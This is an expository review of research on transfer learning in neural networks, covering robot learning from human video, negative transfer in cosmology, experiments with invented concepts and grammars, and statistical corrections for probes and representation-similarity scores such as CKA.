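Robots learn from demonstrations, which are slow to collect because a person has to operate the robot. Videos of people doing housework are much easier to make, but human hands look and move differently from robot arms. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested when a robot can learn from such videos. Their model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of robot demonstrations and a few hours of human video, treating the person as another kind of robot.

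Kareer and colleagues added human videos that showed things missing from the robot demonstrations, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a new rule. Success at tidying a spice rack in the unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%. The robot demonstrations showed how to put eggs in a carton but not how to sort them by colour, and adding human videos of sorting raised accuracy from 57% to 78%.

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on more or less varied data. Without robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, the human videos gave no benefit. With three quarters or more, the videos helped substantially, and they helped most when pretraining also included other types of robot. The videos may even have made models with less varied pretraining worse at one task, tidying the top of a dresser. The model's size didn't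 change, so parameter count doesn't explain this threshold. But the more varied pretraining sets were also larger, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

Kareer and colleagues propose that a shared representation explains the transfer. In two-dimensional plots of the model's activations, human and robot scenes formed separate groups when there was little pretraining and overlapped when pretraining was varied. Such plots can distort distances, and the overlap could accompany better transfer without causing it.

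Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, give a reason to doubt that the overlap is necessary. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video used in pretraining from 1% of their collection to all of it, both for a model that predicts only movements and for one that also predicts future video. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by similar amounts, 20.2% for the movement model and 18.8% for the video model. Yet human and robot activations moved closer together in the movement model and showed no consistent change in the video model. The comparison used averaged activations from image patches, so it could have missed a shared representation of movement elsewhere in the video model.

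More human video didn't consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger position. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors in tracking hands on video hide these finer movements, and that robot fingers may need different adjustments when they touch an object. Doubling the language-and-vision part of the movement model from 4 to 8 billion parameters didn't change how much the model gained from the videos. The video model gained less when the researchers replaced its 14-billion-parameter base with a 5-billion-parameter one, but the smaller base also came from a different model release.

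After further training on robot data, the success rate in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the movement model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the video model. In 240 trials each, that is 13 more successes for the movement model and 14 for the video model. Either increase could be due to chance, although both models improved.

### Cosmology and negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when pretraining makes a model worse at a task than it would otherwise have been. A cosmology experiment in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen even when the pretraining task and the new task are closely related.

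Cosmologists train networks on simulated universes to infer physical quantities from the distribution of matter. Simulations of the standard model of cosmology take relatively little compute, while those that include new physics often take far more. Krishnaraj and colleagues pretrained small networks on 22,000 standard simulations, in which neutrinos have no mass, then fine-tuned them on simulations in which neutrinos have mass. During pretraining, they gave each network a spare output with no assigned meaning, which could later be used for the neutrino mass.

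When the input was the power spectrum, a summary of how unevenly matter is spread at different scales, pretraining reduced the number of new simulations needed to reach a given total error by almost a factor of ten. With a modified version of this summary that is much more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining still reduced the total error, but it worsened the estimates of neutrino mass and of σ₈, which measures how strongly matter clumps together.

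Changes in neutrino mass and σ₈ can have similar effects on the data. In the pretraining simulations, only σ₈ could produce some of these patterns, so the network learned to attribute them to σ₈. Once the simulations included massive neutrinos, it had to unlearn part of this association. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new output part made this problem worse, and with the more sensitive summary, even the total error was higher than without pretraining. With fewer than 100 new simulations, though, freezing did about as well as the other methods.

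The hospital could run into the same problem. A model pretrained mostly on film reviews might represent "negative" as something bad, but a negative test result in a doctor's notes is often good news. Full fine-tuning could change that representation if the 200 notes contain enough such examples, while a linear probe could only reweight the model's existing features.

In *FastPM* (2026), by contrast, the low-compute simulations approximate the same physics as the high-compute ones, so the patterns mean the same thing in both. Pretrained networks needed only 5–15% as many high-compute simulations as networks without pretraining to reach a given accuracy. Pretraining also helped when the high-compute simulations included the behaviour of gas, which the low-compute ones left out. In that case, it reduced the total compute used for simulations about fivefold.

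### Comparing the cases

In most of these fields, how well pretraining matched the task seems to have mattered more than model size. Similar data isn't enough for a good match. The chemical model handled the downstream molecules better and better, but filling in symbols didn't require information about most of the properties that chemists wanted. In cosmology, the pretraining task did require features that the new task needed, but one pattern now had a second possible cause. Both problems could affect large models as well as small ones.

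Variety is a plausible remedy, since a model that has seen a pattern in many settings is less likely to tie it to one cause. The EEG and robot results support this, but neither study changed variety alone. Variety also has to include the right kind of data. Data from millions of ordinary cells were less useful for predicting the effects of altering a gene than data from a much smaller set of experiments that altered genes.

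The evidence is weakest in its comparisons with untrained networks. Wong and colleagues compared pretrained and random weights in only one network, and the EEG researchers did so only at their smallest model size. Li and colleagues tested random networks at several sizes, though only with frozen weights, and found that part of the apparent benefit of size did not come from pretraining. The same could be true of the larger chemical and EEG models.

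## Experiments with invented concepts

If a hospital's model classifies "patient denies chest pain" correctly, it may have reused a general concept of denial, or its pretraining data may have contained nearly the same phrase. Researchers can separate these possibilities by inventing a concept. They write rules or facts in nonsense words, train a model on them, and test it on a task that shares only the underlying pattern. Because they wrote the data, they know exactly what the two tasks have in common.

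### One grammar, two vocabularies

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, built such a test from three translation tasks. In task B, a model translates English sentences into a formal notation, so that "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL). B's training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, but some test sentences have up to twelve, so a model can't learn the full grammar from B alone. Task A has the same grammar, but the researchers drew its words at random from a word list, so its sentences read like nonsense. Task C has the same words and input sentences as A, but reverses the word order of the output.

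Each model was trained on B alone, on A and then B, or on C and then B. If a model learns the grammar from A, training on A should help with B even though the two share almost no words. Training on C shouldn't help. Task C is a necessary comparison because extra training can help for other reasons, and sometimes even pretraining on meaningless data does. The table shows the share of test sentences that each model translated without mistakes.

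| Model | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, pretrained | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT2-Medium, pretrained | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5-Base, random weights | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT2-Medium, random weights | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

Task A added 53 points for the pretrained T5 model and 40 for the pretrained GPT-2 model, while task C added nothing, so the models must have carried over something about the grammar. An and colleagues found the same pattern with logical operators and a weaker version with real languages, where training on German-to-French translation improved English-to-Romanian translation.

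The benefit depended on ordinary pretraining. Networks that started from random weights learned task A well, getting more than 98% of new sentences right, but learning it improved their results on task B by two points at most.

Larger models gained more from task A. These are the results for the test with deeply nested clauses:

| Model | B only | A, then B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 9.0% | 34.4% | 25.4 points |
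| T5-Base | 23.1% | 88.2% | 65.1 points |
| T5-Large | 19.5% | 94.0% | 74.5 points |
| GPT2 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.5 points |
| GPT2-Medium | 2.0% | 48.9% | 46.9 points |
| GPT2-Large | 3.4% | 68.7% | 65.3 points |

The published average for T5-Small on B alone is higher than the published maximum, so one of them must be a misprint. Whichever is wrong, the gain is between 25 and 32 points. Because each model has its own control, this is unusually direct evidence that larger pretrained models are better at reusing a rule.

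All-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the differences, though, as in the example of extracting ten facts from a note. The correct translations average about 77 tokens. If errors on different tokens were independent, T5-Small's score of 34.4% would correspond to getting 98.6% of tokens right, and T5-Large's score of 94.0% to getting 99.9% right. T5-Large is still better, but T5-Small has learned more of the grammar than one would think from its score.

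During training on task A, T5-Base reached 90% of its final accuracy on A about 48,000 steps before it reached 90% of its final benefit for task B. Stopping once the model did well on A would have missed much of the gain on B. In the chemistry and EEG experiments, however, long pretraining sometimes made downstream results worse, so there is no general rule about when to stop.

Some transfer also remained when the grammars only partly matched. When An and colleagues changed part of A's output grammar, T5-Base scored between 29.1% and 41.6% on B, compared with 88.2% for a perfect match and 23.1% without training on A. Training on several different grammars raised the best mismatched score from 41.6% to 55.3%. But when the mixture included the correct grammar, the model scored 74.0%, below the 88.2% it reached after training on that grammar alone. Variety helps when the needs of the later task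 are unknown, as Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory suggests, but training only on the correct grammar works better when they are known.

An and colleagues also looked for the grammar inside T5-Base. The model has 432 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. About a dozen of them mattered much more for the deeply nested test sentences than for B's training sentences. Freezing the 36 most important heads while the model trained on B raised its accuracy from 92.8% to 96.6%, whereas freezing 36 random heads made no difference. This suggests that the heads already contained something the model needed for B, and that ordinary fine-tuning partly overwrote it.

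### How far a single fact spreads

People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but will be less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn to generalise this way just from predicting the next token. The study used eight invented entities, with names like "bisder" and "ruper", arranged in a family tree of four pairs that form two groups of four. The two members of a pair share six properties, members of the same group share at least four, and all eight entities share two. The training sentences only state properties, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mention the categories.

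One entity in a pair then gets an extra property, so the text includes "bisder chubbles bragely" but never the same statement about bisder's partner, ruper. If the model has learned that the two belong together, it should give "ruper chubbles bragely" a fairly high probability. For comparison, each of the six entities outside the pair has its own extra property, and the model should give a lower probability to sentences that attribute those properties to ruper.

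Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 training steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch contained invented facts, which made up about 2–4% of the tokens, and the rest was the models' usual pretraining text. The researchers then calculated

induction advantage = average over templates of [log *p*(*P* | target) − average over *i* of log *p*(*Cᵢ* | target)],

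where the target is ruper, *P* is its partner's extra property, the *Cᵢ* are the six comparison properties, and a template is a sentence frame such as "It was found that …". Ten of the twelve templates didn't appear in training. All the properties being compared use the same verb, so only the probability of the adverb counts.

In an example with invented numbers, one template leads the model to give "bragely" a probability of 0.08, three of the six comparison adverbs 0.04 each and the other three 0.01 each. The logarithms of the six comparison probabilities average log(0.02), so the advantage is log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. With another template, "bragely" gets 0.03 and all six comparisons get 0.02, for an advantage of about 0.41. The two advantages average 0.90, so the model gives the partner's property about 2.4 times the probability of a typical property from outside the pair.

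Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) both came to assign a clearly higher probability to the partner's property than to the comparison properties. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so that nothing indicated which entities belonged together. The shared properties must therefore have caused it. The models' activations also came to reflect the tree. A clustering method recovered the tree perfectly from OLMo 2's activations and almost perfectly from Pythia's.

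Sobotka and colleagues added the same facts to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, including models with no pretraining. With a few exceptions, the induction advantage was larger in later checkpoints. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that networks need ordinary pretraining before they learn a rule in a reusable form.

When every model trained on the same invented facts, however, the induction advantage was smaller in larger models, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion). Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model memorises the separate facts so quickly that it gains little by grouping the entities. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage in the first 1,000 steps. But some other effect of size could explain both trends, and the researchers didn't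 test whether slowing memorisation would restore the advantage.

Both the invented facts and the models' tendency to extend them faded within a few hundred steps after the facts stopped appearing in the training text. Models that had first learned one grouping of the entities learned a conflicting grouping less well than models that had not learned the first.

### Why size helped with grammar but not with categories

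The fixed amount of data can't fully explain the disagreement, because An and colleagues also compared model sizes on equal data. With only 1,700 examples of task A, T5-Small scored 28.3% on the nested test, T5-Base 75.1% and T5-Large 90.4%. Larger models also scored higher on each of the seven larger datasets they tried.

The number of separate items to learn is a more likely reason. The invented family tree has just 55 facts, and each appeared at least once in every batch for 5,000 steps. A large model can easily memorise that many one by one. Task A usually had about 34,000 sentences, which each model saw about 23 times, so the models had much more to gain from finding the grammar. Even the 1,700-sentence version had far more to memorise than the family tree. Huang and colleagues' larger language models also gave correct answers for pairs they hadn't seen in training, and a simple rule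 covered many of the cases there too.

The two experiments also define success differently. In task B, the grammar determines one correct translation for each test sentence. But nothing in the taxonomy text implies that ruper chubbles bragely. Seven properties in the text each belong to exactly one entity, so a model that learned this pattern would be correct not to extend bisder's extra property to other entities. A larger model's lower induction advantage could therefore mean that it fits the data more accurately, and it might still have learned the categories.

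A fairer test of reuse would give models the categories first and a new fact later. Sobotka and colleagues did this with two models of about a billion parameters each, trained only on the shared properties. When a prompt then introduced a new property for one entity, the models extended it to the entity's partner. If the prompt repeatedly grouped the entities differently, the models used the prompt's grouping instead. Running the same test on larger and smaller models would show whether size weakens the categories themselves or only the tendency to extend facts during training.

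The result on size is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Each model kept the learning rate from its original pretraining, so the learning rate may have varied with size. The experiment also held the data fixed, whereas in practice developers give larger models more data. Sobotka and colleagues point out that a larger model may need more exposure before it groups the entities. The result still matters for a hospital adding a few dozen local abbreviations to a model's training, because a larger model may remember each abbreviation perfectly without applying what it has learned to similar ones.

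### What a model assumes when it has few examples

Pretraining influences which solution a model finds when it has few examples, as Anguita and colleagues showed for very simple networks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests which solutions a pretrained model favours. It examines how the model behaves when it learns something new, whereas a linear probe examines the model's activations.

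Suppose a model has trained on sequences of moves along a row of five squares, where each move is left, right or stay. Starting from square 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2. A model that keeps track of the position should treat these two sequences alike in any new task that depends only on position. The probe has four steps:

1. The researchers decide which hidden state the model ought to have learned, in this case the position.
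2. They make many small datasets by randomly labelling each position 0 or 1, so that sequences ending on the same square always get the same label.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They record each copy's predictions for new sequences and compare them in pairs.

Two scores summarise the comparisons. The first measures how often the model gives the same answer to sequences that end in the same state, and the second measures how often it gives different answers to sequences that end in different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means the model's answers are uninformative about the state and 1 is perfect.

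On the five-square task, a pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. Older recurrent designs did better, and one scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, pretraining barely changed the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike (0.70, against 0.71 without pretraining) but lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62.

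The reason seems to be that the models were pretrained only to predict the next move. They tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which they never needed to tell apart. Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory of task diversity would predict this kind of gap. Network designs with better scores also did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces.

To apply the same idea to physics, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. In Newtonian mechanics, the motion of the bodies depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore created 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of these quantities and fine-tuned a copy of the model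 on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different physical states, and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. On a larger set of solar systems, they searched for a formula that would reproduce the model's predictions of the force's strength. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search found a different and physically meaningless formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

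Some of the model's failure on force strength was unavoidable, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so no model could work out that mass from the positions. But this doesn't explain the whole result, because the predictions for our solar system were still poor after the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The model also did badly in a version with two bodies of similar mass. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because a formula search can return something odd whenever predictions are inaccurate, even if the model uses one method throughout.

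The experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning a reusable concept. It provides little evidence about the effect of scale, because Vafa and colleagues tested one model size on one narrow kind of data. The concept of force would have been more useful to a model that also had to predict tides or falling objects.

### Teaching a concept to one skill and testing another

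Researchers can apply the same control to ordinary concepts by deciding where a model encounters them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learn both to answer questions about images of simple computer-generated shapes and to generate such images from descriptions. In one run, the researchers removed every example involving yellow from the image-generation data but kept yellow in the questions and captions. In another, they did the reverse. A comparison model never encountered yellow, so any advantage over it on the task without yellow had to come from the other skill.

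Colours and shapes didn't transfer between understanding and generation in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than one trained without the concept. Spatial relations, size and number transferred from understanding to generation, but only number transferred the other way, and only slightly. The researchers used 100 prompts or questions per concept, so small differences could easily be noise.

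Fine-tuning gave different results. When the researchers added the missing colour or shape back into the training data, models that had already learned to draw it learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control. Their accuracy, averaged over the 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, was 13 to 27 points higher. Learning to answer questions about a colour first didn't help models learn to draw it, and doing the same with a shape helped only a little.

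A model may therefore need fine-tuning before it can reuse a concept it has learned. A test before fine-tuning would have found no transfer of colour. The clinical models that predicted outcomes at near chance before fine-tuning may be a similar case, and failure before fine-tuning on labelled notes isn't enough reason for a hospital to reject a model.

### Combining rules that a model already knows

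Reuse should be most valuable when a new task combines familiar parts. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, tested this with small networks that learn by trial and error. The board holds nine coloured shapes, and the network has to put each of them into one of four buckets. The game accepts or rejects every move according to a rule that the network has to work out. Mathew and colleagues count the moves it makes before it can string together ten correct ones, and define

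transfer ratio = moves needed after learning other rules / moves needed from scratch.

A ratio below 1 means that the earlier training helped, although the ratio doesn't count the moves spent on the earlier rules.

One target rule combined two simpler rules, one about taking the pieces in reading order and the other about which bucket is nearest. Networks that had already learned the two parts separately, in either order, learned the combination about five times faster (a ratio of about 0.2). This happened only when the input listed each object's colour, shape and position together. When the input consisted of separate maps of the board for each colour and shape, most ratios stayed close to 1. Those networks seem to have learned rules tied to particular squares, because their error rates typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75% when pieces appeared on squares they hadn't seen in training.

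Some apparently unrelated rules also gave strong positive transfer, so the gain can't all come from reusing the two parts. Other unrelated rules slowed learning, and this interference was sometimes worse with the list of objects than with the maps. The networks were small and the researchers didn't vary their size, but the result shows that the format of a model's input can determine whether it learns a reusable rule.

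In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt and colleagues (2025) trained standard neural networks on some combinations of a set of basic operations and tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. Increasing the data and the network size led to success on the new combinations, as long as the training tasks covered the possibilities well enough. They also proved that the number of neurons a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of basic operations. For example, twenty operations taken three at a time give 1,140 combinations, but the network doesn't need separate neurons for each one.

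Redhardt and colleagues' results are a reason to expect larger networks to reuse parts when tasks share them, even if the networks have room to learn every task separately. The tasks in Huang and colleagues' mathematical model do not share parts, so this reasoning does not apply to them. But Redhardt and colleagues' results concern unseen combinations within one family of tasks, not transfer from broad pretraining to a different kind of task.

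### New puzzles for large pretrained models

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain large reasoning models repeatedly, but they can still give them new tasks. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, a model sees three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to new grids. The puzzles cover 16 familiar concepts, such as inside and outside, counting, and sorting objects into order.

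Larger models did better within every family. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 63.5% between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, from 28.1% to 45.4% between the 20- and 120-billion versions of GPT-OSS, and from 4.0% to 10.5% between the 8- and 32-billion versions of Qwen3. Size mattered less than model generation, since the 27-billion Qwen3.5 model beat both the older 32-billion Qwen3 model and the 120-billion GPT-OSS model. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, so stronger models may well do better.

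Every puzzle had ten test grids, which makes it possible to check whether a model has found the rule or only gets some cases right. The best model solved 63.5% of grids overall. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, independently, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. If it either found the rule completely or failed completely, it would solve all ten in 63.5%. The actual result is between the two, so the model probably applies a correct rule reliably in some puzzles and a partly correct one in others.

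Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the example grids. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, more than either Qwen3 model. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58.3% of puzzles, better than any of the pretrained models did with three. The small network trained on all 1,600 puzzles and received more examples of each, so these results don't measure transfer. They do suggest that pretraining helps here in large part by letting a model manage with very few examples, and that 21 more examples can help more than a model a thousand times larger.

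In the best model, activations were more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles that merely shared one of the 16 concepts. Two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, and in 71.6% after controlling for how similar the grids looked. For the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5%. If the model has reusable concepts for these puzzles, they may be closer to "recolour this" than to "inside and outside", but Mondorf and colleagues haven't changed the activations to test whether the model's answers depend on them.

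## Measuring representations: probes, similarity scores and extracted features

Mondorf and colleagues found similar activations for puzzles that needed the same operation, but such similarity is evidence of a shared concept only if it exceeds what would be expected by chance. Researchers look for shared concepts with probes, scores that compare two models, and tools that split activations into features. All three methods can give impressive results on a network that has learned nothing. The spurious part of the result often grows with the size of the network, so claims about size depend heavily on the null baseline.

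### What a probe can memorise

A probe for denial could score 90% on the hospital's notes without finding any representation of denial. If patients in the labelled notes usually deny fever and usually report chest pain, the probe could learn the usual label for each symptom, because the activations encode which symptom a sentence mentions.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect whether a probe is memorising labels, using the example of a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control task. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and apply it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them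 word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose the hospital's probe scores 90% on denial and 85% on random labels for symptoms, while a simpler probe scores 88% and 60%. The simpler probe is better evidence that the model represents denial, because its selectivity is 28 points, compared with 5 for the hospital's probe. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

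*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking little like real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed to mislead. Its prompt-based probe scored about 94% on parts of speech but also 74% on the control, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, while another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe, because a representation that identifies each word makes the random labels easy to look up. This violates the control's assumption that the representation contains nothing useful for predicting those labels.

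A control is easier to interpret when it targets one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The average margin was 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The hospital could do the same by shuffling labels among notes that have similar lengths and mention the same symptom.

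### When a probe works in another context

Even a selective probe shows only that a representation exists in the context where researchers trained it. The abstraction score, which is the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, measures whether the representation is the same in both. *How are linear representations learned?* also derives how well a probe trained in one context should work in the other. Suppose researchers train a probe on recipes with and without dairy, then use it to separate denied symptoms from reported ones. If the notes' scores along the probe's direction roughly follow a bell curve, the error rate is about

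Φ(−α × *s*/(2σ)),

where α is the abstraction score, *s* is the distance between the average denial and the average report, σ is the spread of the notes' scores, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

Here is an invented example for a model with only two activations:

| Average representation | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe with dairy | 0 | 0 |
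| Recipe without dairy | 4 | 0 |
| Note reporting chest pain | 3 | 1 |
| Note denying chest pain | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The step from presence to absence is (4, 0) in the recipes and (2.4, 3.2) in the notes. Both steps have length 4, so the cosine between them is (4 × 2.4 + 0 × 3.2)/(4 × 4) = 0.6. With a spread of 1, the recipe probe misclassifies Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%, of the notes. It would misclassify 2.3% if the two steps pointed the same way, and would do no better than chance if they were at right angles.

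A high abstraction score doesn't guarantee a useful probe. Even with perfectly aligned directions, the error would be 31% if the average denial and the average report were only 1 apart. The formula also assumes that researchers reset the probe's threshold for the notes. The recipe probe's threshold is 2 on the first activation, halfway between the two kinds of recipe, but both kinds of note average above 2. If half the notes were denials, the unadjusted probe would misclassify about 42% of them all, mostly by labelling reports as denials. The hospital could fix this with a few labelled notes, because it could keep the same direction and would only have to find a new threshold.

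Two contexts can also share a direction just because they share words. "The patient denies chest pain" and "the minister denies wrongdoing" both contain "denies", and even a network with random weights might represent the word's effect similarly in both sentences. The abstraction score of a random network is therefore a sensible null baseline. Comparing contexts that express negation with different words, such as recipes that say "without" and clinical notes that say "denies", would avoid the problem.

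*How are linear representations learned?* measured abstraction in the open language model Gemma 4 for 18 pairs of languages, using 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre" for each. A high score means that switching from, for example, English to Spanish changes the model's activations in the same way whichever word it is processing. The theory predicts that a network's nonlinear functions usually reduce abstraction. Removing one such function just before the measured activations raised abstraction for all 18 pairs, but it raised probe accuracy in the new context by only about one percentage point on average.

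The same theory covers depth but no other aspect of model size. In simplified linear networks, greater depth leads to better-aligned directions at the end of training, provided the training targets represent the concept more consistently than the inputs do. Small image networks followed the same pattern. The theory also predicts that alignment can peak during training and then fall to its final level. This could partly explain why some of the chemical and EEG models were most useful before the end of pretraining, but the paper didn't test that.

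### Whether larger models become more alike

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when one models text and another models images. The proposed reason is that they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, a large model's representations depend more on the world than on its pretraining task, which would make them easier to reuse. The evidence comes from giving two models matching inputs, such as images and their captions, and scoring how similar their activations are.

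Some of these scores rise as models get larger, even when the models have nothing in common. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each model's activations so that the two sums rise and fall together across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums and averages their correlations. If two random networks each produce 1,000 activations for 1,000 inputs, a weighted sum of either network's activations can match any set of 1,000 values, one per input, so their canonical correlation is perfect. The hospital's 200 notes would therefore be far too few to compare models with thousands of activations per layer.

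Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is less extreme. It is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) recommended CKA partly because CKA, unlike CCA, found consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starts. But CKA scores are also above zero for unrelated activations. For *n* inputs and *d* independent random activations in each model, the expected score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for networks with 1,024 activations and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. Real activations are correlated, which lowers this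 baseline, but it still tends to be higher for wider models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA can approach 1 as networks get wider, even when the true similarity is much lower. Depth can also inflate the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 80 and 24 layers give 1,920 chances to find a high score, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

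Their correction works by breaking the link between the two models' inputs:

1. Compute the similarity score for the real pairs of inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption goes with a random image, and compute the score again. If the result is the best match over all layers, use the same shuffle for every layer and take the best match again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
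4. Replace the real score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* is below τ.

Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two large ones have a CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80. The large models look much more alike by raw CKA, but both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 images with text. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with the image models from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Other scores that compare the whole pattern of activations behaved similarly.

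Agreement on nearest neighbours held up much better. For each item, the researchers listed the ten most similar items according to each model and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. With 1,024 items, chance overlap is about 1%, however wide the networks are. The correlation between this overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85 after correction. But the models didn't agree on how far apart the neighbours were, so the researchers proposed a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close together.

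In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues dispute whether the agreement is only local. They used the same 204 pairs of models and linked each model's 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. They then counted the links that appeared in both models' trees. After correction, the overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds, because such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The two measures were also almost interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

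The follow-up is more informative about distances. You et al. gave each shared link a weight of exp(−*g*/τ), where *g* is the gap between the logarithms of the two models' distances and τ here sets how large a gap to tolerate. If one model's distance is 10% longer than the other's, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. Averaged over all pairs, the agreement on neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these settings, and the tree measure fell almost identically. The weights can only lower the score, so some fall was inevitable. But the trend with model size also flattened, which suggests that larger models agree more about which items are related but not much more about exact distances.

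Better scores may eventually make some of these corrections unnecessary. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a limited sample gives the right value on average in every case. They propose a related distance that has one.

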